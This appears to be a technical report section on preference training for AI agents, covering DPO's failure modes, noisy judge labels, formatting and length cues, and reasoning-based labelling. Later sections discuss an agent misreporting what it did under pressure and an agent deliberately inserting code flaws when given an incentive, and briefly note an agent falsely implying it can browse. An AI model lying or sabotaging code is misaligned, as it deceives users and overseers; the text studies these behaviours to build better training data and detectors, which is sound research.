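In a branch or correction pair, the rejected output is usually something the model tends to do, so the reference model often gives it a higher probability than the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine what DPO can promise for such pairs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older route with a separate reward model. For any model $\pi$, let

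$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x),$$

which is positive if the model favours the chosen output. By the closed-form solution given earlier, the best model under the RLHF objective has

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected output strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is still negative, so even the best model favours the rejected output. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens in the data.

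Suppose the reference model sets High with probability 0.2 and Low with 0.6, so $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −1.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward has to exceed 0.11 for the best model to favour High. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who picks High 53% of the time meets that threshold, so almost any clear preference is enough. If the reference model instead gives the chosen output a probability of 0.0001 and the rejected one 0.60, the judge has to pick the chosen output about 70% of the time. The best model may therefore still favour the rejected output when the difference between the two is subtle, or when the reference model would almost never produce the chosen one.

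The claim about equivalence seems too strong. The derivation of the DPO loss from the RLHF objective holds whichever output the reference model favours, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best RLHF model also ranks these pairs wrongly. Their condition looks more like a limitation of both methods than a difference between them.

They are right that a falling DPO loss can hide the problem. Any model with $\delta_\pi$ between $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and zero has a lower loss on the pair than the reference model but still favours the rejected output. They add that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. How much it weakens depends on $\beta$. In the High and Low example, the weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.47 by the time the two outputs are equally likely, which barely slows training. With $\beta = 1$, the weight at that point is 0.25,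 and for the pair that starts at 0.0001 and 0.60 it is only 0.0002.

This failure differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen output loses probability but often remains more likely than the rejected one. In this failure, the chosen output may gain probability and still never become more likely than the rejected one. A developer can detect both failures with the log-probabilities that DPO already computes. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that requires the trained model to favour the chosen output, and report strong benchmark results with it.

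### Changing the loss or the pairs

The most direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the probability of the chosen output itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. In Yuan and colleagues' summarization experiments, losses with an explicit term for the chosen output consistently raised its probability. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult, however. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that with common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$), the added term pushes the chosen output's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Its share grows during training because the weight in DPO shrinks while $\alpha$ stays fixed. Training then becomes mostly imitation and can move the model far from the reference. In their analysis of a single pair, $\alpha$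 values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix the problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model too far.

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, steps in only when the chosen output has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_c)\big).$$

Cho and colleagues object that this loss, like DPO's, can still become arbitrarily small if the rejected output's probability goes to zero, even when the chosen output's probability falls, as long as it doesn't go to zero too. On a toy task with four prompts, they found that the rejected outputs dominated training under DPOP, as they do under DPO. But DPOP was among the losses that raised the chosen output's probability in the experiments on summaries, so the objection may matter less in practice.

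Their own method, Bounded-DPO or BDPO, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected output. Wherever the trained model's probability for the rejected output appears in the DPO loss, BDPO uses a mixture instead:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r\mid x) = \gamma\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x).$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. If the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the chosen output keeps at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its original probability. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a chosen output that starts at 0.50 can't fall below 0.25, though its probability isn't guaranteed to increase. Cho and colleagues report that BDPO outperformed the existing losses in their tests.

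The worked example shows the effects these losses can have when only the hidden state changes. The table gives the probabilities that minimize each loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| BDPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

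All three remedies avoid DPO's collapse into Yes, but none both raises the probability of No and lowers that of Never, as the pair was meant to do. The likelihood term raises both, DPOP leaves both where they started, and BDPO stops after a smaller drop in probability than DPO's. A real model has thousands of dimensions in which to separate the two tokens, so the conflict is rarely this complete. Still, the closer two outputs are in the model's representation, the less changing the loss function can help, and the better it is to replace or discard the pair.

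### One-token pairs that helped and one-token pairs that harmed

Training on one-token pairs, such as preferring "No" over "Never", did harm. But one-token pairs from Pivotal Token Search improved Phi-4's performance in mathematics, and those built around cliff tokens also helped, so any explanation of the harm must also account for these gains.

Output length can't explain the difference between these results. Abdin and colleagues argue for single-token pairs because comparing next-token probabilities means little once two texts have diverged, so the signal should come from the first tokens that differ. The sentiment experiment supports this only as a reason to avoid shared endings, and the No over Never pair has no ending either. Yuan and colleagues prove that one-token pairs behave well if the hidden states stay fixed. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result under the same assumption,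 but the experiments where they found harm concern what happens when the hidden states change.

CHES doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Both tokens of a one-token pair follow the same context, so the model predicts them from the same hidden state $\mathbf{v}$, and the score is $\langle \mathbf{v},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 = 0$. The score is therefore zero for No over Never, High over Low and every pivotal pair. A developer with one-token branch pairs would have to compare the output vectors instead.

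The amount of data also differs, since the No and Never runs used one prompt each, but the refusal experiment used many and still went wrong. More pairs can add to displacement. If some users want High and others want Low, the dataset needs pairs in both directions, and according to the analysis by Razin and colleagues, each pair that rejects High tends to lower its probability in similar contexts where High is right. The starting probabilities don't fully explain the falls either. Supervised training had pushed the probabilities of most chosen tokens close to 1, which left them little room to rise, but models without that training showed similar falls.

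A better candidate is the rejected token's effect on the chance of success. In Pivotal Token Search, the rejected token lowers that chance compared with the average over everything the model might output next. Moving probability away from it therefore tends to help, even if the chosen token loses some too. In the following invented case, the chosen token's probability falls by a quarter, but the model still solves more problems.

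| | Chosen token | Rejected token | Other tokens | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the token | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | |
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

"Never", however, is a correct answer. It does better than the average over "No", "Never" and "Yes", so lowering its probability does harm unless that probability goes to "No". The same is true of the second refusal in a pair of refusals.

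The sources are consistent with this explanation, but none of them tests it. The evidence for Phi-4 is benchmark scores, which could have risen with or without displacement. The explanation also assumes that the other tokens gain roughly in proportion to their probability, but the theory predicts that the gains depend on the output vectors. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, which fits the explanation poorly because suppressing a compliant answer should have left more room for refusals. The geometry of the hidden states may matter more in that case.

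A direct test would train one model on both kinds of one-token pair and record the probabilities of the chosen token, the rejected token and the main alternatives. For a pair that prefers High to Low, the alternatives would include choosing Medium and leaving the menu alone. Both are wrong if the user asked for High, so a fall in High's probability would be harmful unless Low's probability fell more and the agent later corrected the other mistakes. For a menu with one right option, a developer should therefore stop training or change the pairs when the chosen option starts to lose probability, even if the training loss is still falling.

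## When the label is unreliable or tracks something else

A pair that branches at the right step can still train the wrong behaviour if the judge marked the worse output as chosen, or if the chosen outputs share some other feature that is easier to learn than the wanted behaviour. Changing the loss does little about either problem, because every version of it treats the labels as correct.

### Wrong labels on close pairs

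In some pairs, neither output is better. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, point out that GPT-4 gave the two answers practically the same score in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. If a developer marks one answer in such a pair as chosen anyway, DPO initially gives the pair the same weight as any other.

The best evidence on judges for agents comes from Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 trajectory pairs presented in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools. A panel of judge models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5. The median scores differ by one point in near-miss pairs and by two or more in clear pairs.

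One of their same-trajectory pairs has an obvious difference. After a long conversation about a hospital's computer problems, the user asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the tablets. One continuation is a refusal and the other contains the script. Another example is much closer. A user asks about storms in Tampa Bay, but the agent's tools can only search for wallpapers. In both answers, the agent admits that it has no weather tool, then falsely offers to look up the weather with "other tools". In the rejected answer, it also asks whether the user has a preferred weather website, which wrongly implies that it can browse. The false offer comes before the answers diverge, so DPO on this pair would not directly discourage it.

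Wang and colleagues report results by type of task but not separately for near-miss and clear pairs, so the benchmark can't show how much harder the near-misses are. For each type of task, the table gives the agreement between two human annotators, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the accuracy of two judge models. The planning row is an average of four subsets.

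| Type of task | Human agreement (κ) | Qwen-Plus (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.86 | 55.9 | 84.8 |
| Missing or irrelevant tools | 0.81 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| Recovering from errors | 0.75 | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| Complex planning | 0.71 | 74.1 | 64.0 |

If the annotators picked each side equally often, a κ of 0.86 means they agreed on about 93% of pairs, and 0.71 means about 86%. GPT-5 does best where people agree most, as one would expect if some pairs are harder to judge. Qwen-Plus does best where people agree least. It had the highest overall average of any model tested, 70.0%, but was barely better than chance on refusals. A wrong label can therefore come from a close pair or from a judge that does poorly on a particular behaviour, so a developer has to test the judge on the behaviour in question.

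These accuracies may even overstate how well the judges would do on a developer's unfiltered pairs, because Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which a separate judge disagreed with the label. Several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell fastest for judges that had to read two full trajectories at once. With a same-trajectory pair, the judge needs to read the shared history only once.

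Model judges can also agree closely with human experts. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model pick the best of three trajectories for financial research tasks, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 100 queries was high (κ = 0.89). The trajectories came from three different frontier models, so they may have differed more than near-misses do.

### What random errors cost

Suppose that a judge gets one label in five wrong, and that all the pairs concern the same choice between High and Low. At the first training step every pair has the same weight, so 80 pairs in 100 push the model towards High and 20 push it equally hard towards Low. The average push is

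$$0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6,$$

or 60% of what perfect labels would give. For an error rate $\varepsilon$ it is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A coin-flip label on a tied pair has an error rate of one half in this sense and contributes nothing on average. If 17% of pairs are ties and the judge errs on a tenth of the rest, the average push is $0.83 \times 0.8$, or about 66%.

Errors at this rate slow training more than they misdirect it. With enough pairs from the same context, the DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta M) = 0.8$, where $M$ is the margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, $M = \ln 4 / 0.1 \approx 13.9$, which multiplies the odds of High over Low by about a million. But a real dataset rarely has many pairs from one context, and a large model can memorise individual wrong labels.

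The errors will also cluster. In the invented dataset below, the overall error rate is again 20%, but most of the errors are on close pairs.

| | Pairs | Wrong labels | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 600 | 30 | 540 |
| Close pairs | 400 | 170 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |

Dropping the close pairs would remove 85% of the wrong labels but reduce the net push by a tenth. This is worthwhile when the clear pairs show the same behaviour as the close ones. When the behaviour is subtle, such as asking a slightly better clarifying question, dropping the close pairs isn't an option, and the developer needs a better judge.

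Label errors are often systematic, though everything above assumes they are random. Wang and colleagues found that judges tend to reward unnecessary tool calls, apparently because they score activity as helpfulness. They also found that judges rated "I lack the tools" above a refusal on principle. Training on such labels would teach an agent to make unnecessary tool calls and to cite missing tools instead of refusing on principle, and collecting more labels would only reinforce both habits.

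### Cues from the models that wrote the outputs

Pairs can be labeled without a judge if a larger model writes every chosen output and a smaller one writes every rejected output, as in *Decomposing the Delta*. The chosen output is usually better, but the label also tracks every other difference between the two models.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that more data doesn't remove such cues. Take any feature that an output either has or lacks, such as bold headings. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's outputs that have it and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both outputs have it or both lack it, identifies the chosen output with accuracy

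$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

If the larger model uses bold headings 70% of the time and the smaller one 30%, headings alone predict the label with 70% accuracy. Adding more pairs would average out a judge's random mistakes, but it wouldn't change this accuracy.

Their proof assumes that the two outputs are independent samples, but the formula holds without this assumption. The classifier's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by half the difference between the probability that only the chosen output has the feature and the probability that only the rejected output has it. That difference equals $p_c - p_r$ however the outputs are related, so the result also covers corrections and branch pairs.

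A feature can also look harmless in the dataset as a whole but predict the label within each subject. Suppose the chosen outputs use numbered lists in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of coding answers, while the rejected outputs do the opposite. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, the presence or absence of a list predicts the label with 50% accuracy overall but 90% accuracy within each subject. The model can learn this pattern because the prompt identifies the subject.

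To test whether this matters in training, Curci and colleagues took a dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge, and regenerated the answers with one larger and one smaller model. Training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks from 38.8% to 43.6%. With the regenerated data, the average barely changed, falling by 0.1 points across several choices of generators. The models in the study learned to rank the regenerated pairs correctly much more often than the original pairs but gained less from them, as one would expect if they were learning a shortcut.

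Length alone probably doesn't explain the poor results. The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. But it was longer in only 48% and 44% of the two sets of Olmo 2 pairs, and training on those gave poor results too. Curci and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using 11 formatting features, leaving out length. On answers to grade-school math problems, its AUROC was 83% for one pair of generators and 100%, meaning perfect separation, for another (chance is 50%).

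Drawing the answers from nine models in three quality tiers, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, while Mistral 7B's stayed close to zero. Pooling can't remove a cue that correlates with quality across models, so if better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

The evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the formatting differences removed. The original data also relied on a judge, which may explain part of its better results. Pairs from two fixed generators have worked elsewhere, for Nemotron-8B's reasoning and in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers combined them with judged pairs. Using a fixed pair of generators is therefore a risk to check for, but one that can be worth taking when the quality difference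 is large.

### Length as a cue

Length is a very common cue in preference pairs. The DPO loss sums over tokens, so a longer output contributes more terms. According to *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO drifts towards redundant text when the chosen output is longer, and mainly suppresses the rejected output when the rejected output is longer. Reducing the influence of length for the chosen output alone shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 from 393 tokens to 352, and its score rose from 40.2 to 43.4.

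*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports promoting concise responses when building preference pairs, to keep the chat model concise. Preference training still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 43.3%. Those figures cover the whole DPO stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the concise responses.

Another option is to drop pairs whose outputs differ greatly in length, but for an agent this could remove good pairs. Checking the priority before submitting takes more words than not checking, and the developer may want the agent to check. In such cases it is safer to balance the data so that the shorter output is chosen in about half the pairs. By the formula above, length then doesn't predict which output is chosen, provided the balance also holds within each type of task.

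### Which cues a shared history removes

Both outputs share the same history, so nothing in that history can predict the label. This rules out cues such as a detour before the priority menu, more tool calls on the way there, or filling in the title first.

Anything after the split can still be a cue to which output was chosen. If the agent's own model writes the rejected step and a stronger model writes the correction, the pair has two generators and the formula applies in full. Using one model for both sides removes that difference, but a critic's advice or a hidden instruction can still change how often a phrase appears. With the invented figures used earlier, "I stand by my answer" has a probability of 0.30 under the instruction to hold and 0.05 under the instruction to concede, so checking for that phrase alone would identify the chosen output 62.5% of the time.

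The correct action can become a misleading cue. If every user in the dataset asked for High, the agent can reduce the loss by always setting High, just as a model can learn to be stubborn if the user is wrong in every conversation. Giving the chosen and rejected outputs the same history doesn't prevent this, so the dataset also needs forms where the user asked for Low.

### Right actions reached by bad reasoning

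A checker that looks only at the final action will accept a step that was right by luck. *CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that operate a phone. At each step, its agent summarizes the screen, plans a subtask, decides on an action and writes the command. The agent might misread the screen and still tap the right button.

Their extra evidence is how much each stage of reasoning helps to predict the correct action $a^*$. For stage $k$, with $T_{1:k}$ the reasoning up to and including that stage, the information gain is

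$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid x, T_{1:k})}{p(a^* \mid x, T_{1:k-1})},$$

where separately trained models estimate the two probabilities. If the screen summary raises the probability of the correct action from 0.4 to 0.6, its gain is 0.41. If the plan then lowers it to 0.3, the plan's gain is −0.69.

Liu and colleagues sample ten lines of reasoning for the same screen and history, so the pairs are branch pairs. The chosen output must reach the correct action with a positive information gain at every stage before the command. The rejected output usually reaches a wrong action, but in some pairs both outputs are correct and the rejected one has weaker reasoning. Adding those pairs raised the share of correct actions on AITZ, a set of phone tasks, from 65.9% to 67.0%. DPO with pairs selected by action alone reached 65.4%. On a second set, AMEX, the share was 72.6% with information gain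 and 70.2% without it.

These improvements are modest, and the measure is of limited use for judging early reasoning. At the screen summary, the average gain was almost the same for correct and incorrect outputs (0.077 and 0.067). The gains differed widely only at the action decision (0.058 and −0.425), when the reasoning has practically named the action. A false summary that happens to point to the right button would also score well.

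To label the pair more reliably, the developer would need to check the summary against the screen. The developer could also alter the suspect sentence and let the agent continue. If the action stays the same, the agent probably didn't depend on that sentence, and its reasoning is a poor guide to why it acted. Even good labels for reasoning may not improve results. Cao and colleagues found that DPO on trajectory pairs improved their measures of intermediate reasoning, but the quality of final answers remained a bottleneck.

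### Lies and honest mistakes

If the agent sets the priority to Low and tells the user that it is High, the statement could be a lie or a mistake, and the wording is the same either way. A judge who can see the form can tell that the statement is false, but applying a rule against lying also requires knowing what the model would otherwise have said.

The missing evidence is the model's answer to the same question without pressure. To get it, the developer keeps the history, removes any reason to misreport, such as an angry user or a reward for finishing, and asks the model several times which priority it set. The correct answer in this table is Low.

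| Without pressure | Under pressure | Likely explanation | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model misreports under pressure | Honesty pair: Low over High |
| High | High | The model is mistaken | Accuracy pair, or leave it out |
| Sometimes High, sometimes Low | High | The model is unsure | Prefer checking the form or admitting doubt |
| High | Low | The model is right but contradicts its own neutral answer | Leave it out of honesty training |

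The second row matters most because it is easy to mistake for the first. DPO would raise the probability of "Low" in either case. But if the model's neutral answer is High, the pair trains the model to state something it doesn't otherwise treat as true. Over many such pairs, it might learn to give the answer the judge seems to prefer instead of the one it treats as true.

A neutral answer doesn't prove what the model represents internally, because the model may misreport there too, or the change in wording may have confused it. It helps to ask in several ways and to give the model a practical task that depends on the fact, such as finding all its forms with Low priority. If the answers still conflict, the pair can't support a label about honesty.

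### Deliberate flaws and bugs

Code raises the same difficulty. An agent writes a function that should reject a form with no priority, but the function accepts it. A reader can't tell from the code whether the agent did this on purpose. The agent's intent matters if the developer wants to train against sabotage specifically or train a judge to detect it, but not if the goal is to teach the agent to write correct code, since working code is the right chosen output either way.

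Repeated runs give some evidence of whether a flaw was deliberate. Suppose the flaw appears in 3 of 50 ordinary runs and in 20 of 50 runs where the agent was given a reason to want the check to fail. If ordinary bugs are equally common in both conditions, about 17 of the 20 flaws are due to the incentive. Even if all 17 were deliberate, labeling all 20 "deliberate" would be wrong about 15% of the time, and nobody could say which three were the bugs. The incentive might instead have distracted the agent, so the agent's reasoning about the check is also worth reading, although a model may not write down its reasons.

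The developer can instead create flaws with a known cause by instructing the model to hide them in its output. The labels then reliably show whether the model followed an instruction to insert a flaw. Sabotage that nobody asked for may look different, so a judge trained on instructed sabotage needs testing on other cases.

It is often best to split the trajectory later, where the two causes lead to different behaviour. For example, the developer can ask the agent to review the finished code and report any problems. If other runs show that the agent can find the flaw, one continuation might report it and another might declare the code correct. These outputs differ in behaviour under the rule "report known flaws", and the label no longer depends on guessing why the flaw is there.

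### Checks before training

The easiest check is to measure how often the chosen output is longer than the rejected one, comparing only the text after the split. This should happen in about half the pairs. With 400 pairs and no length bias, the result will fall between about 45% and 55% in 19 cases out of 20. A result well below 50% is as bad as one well above it, because the model can learn to write short outputs as easily as long ones. The developer should run the check separately for each type of task, since opposite biases can cancel in the total.

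The Olmo 2 pairs show that passing this test isn't enough. A second classifier can use formatting and common phrases, with the words that state the decision blanked out so that it can't identify the behaviour from them. It needs to be tested on prompts it wasn't trained on, as Curci and colleagues did. If it still does well, the features it relies on most will usually suggest what to rewrite or balance.

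The developer then runs the order-swap test and discards any pair on which the verdict changed. Wang and colleagues average the two results instead, which is reasonable for scoring a judge but not for labelling. The judge should also be allowed to call a tie, because a forced choice turns a tie into a wrong or arbitrary label.

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. Nath and colleagues keep them but remove the comparison between the two outputs. If both are good, their method only raises the probability of the chosen output, and if both are bad, it only lowers the probability of the rejected one. This keeps more of the data, but it turns part of the training into imitation and requires scores that distinguish good ties from bad ones.

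Someone should read a random sample of pairs by hand, with the labels hidden and the outputs in random order. The reader picks the better output under the stated rule and notes what else differs. If 20 of 100 sampled pairs have wrong labels, the true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. If none do, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. Close pairs need a separate, larger sample. A second reader should check some of the same pairs, and if the two often disagree, the rule needs rewriting before anyone labels more data.
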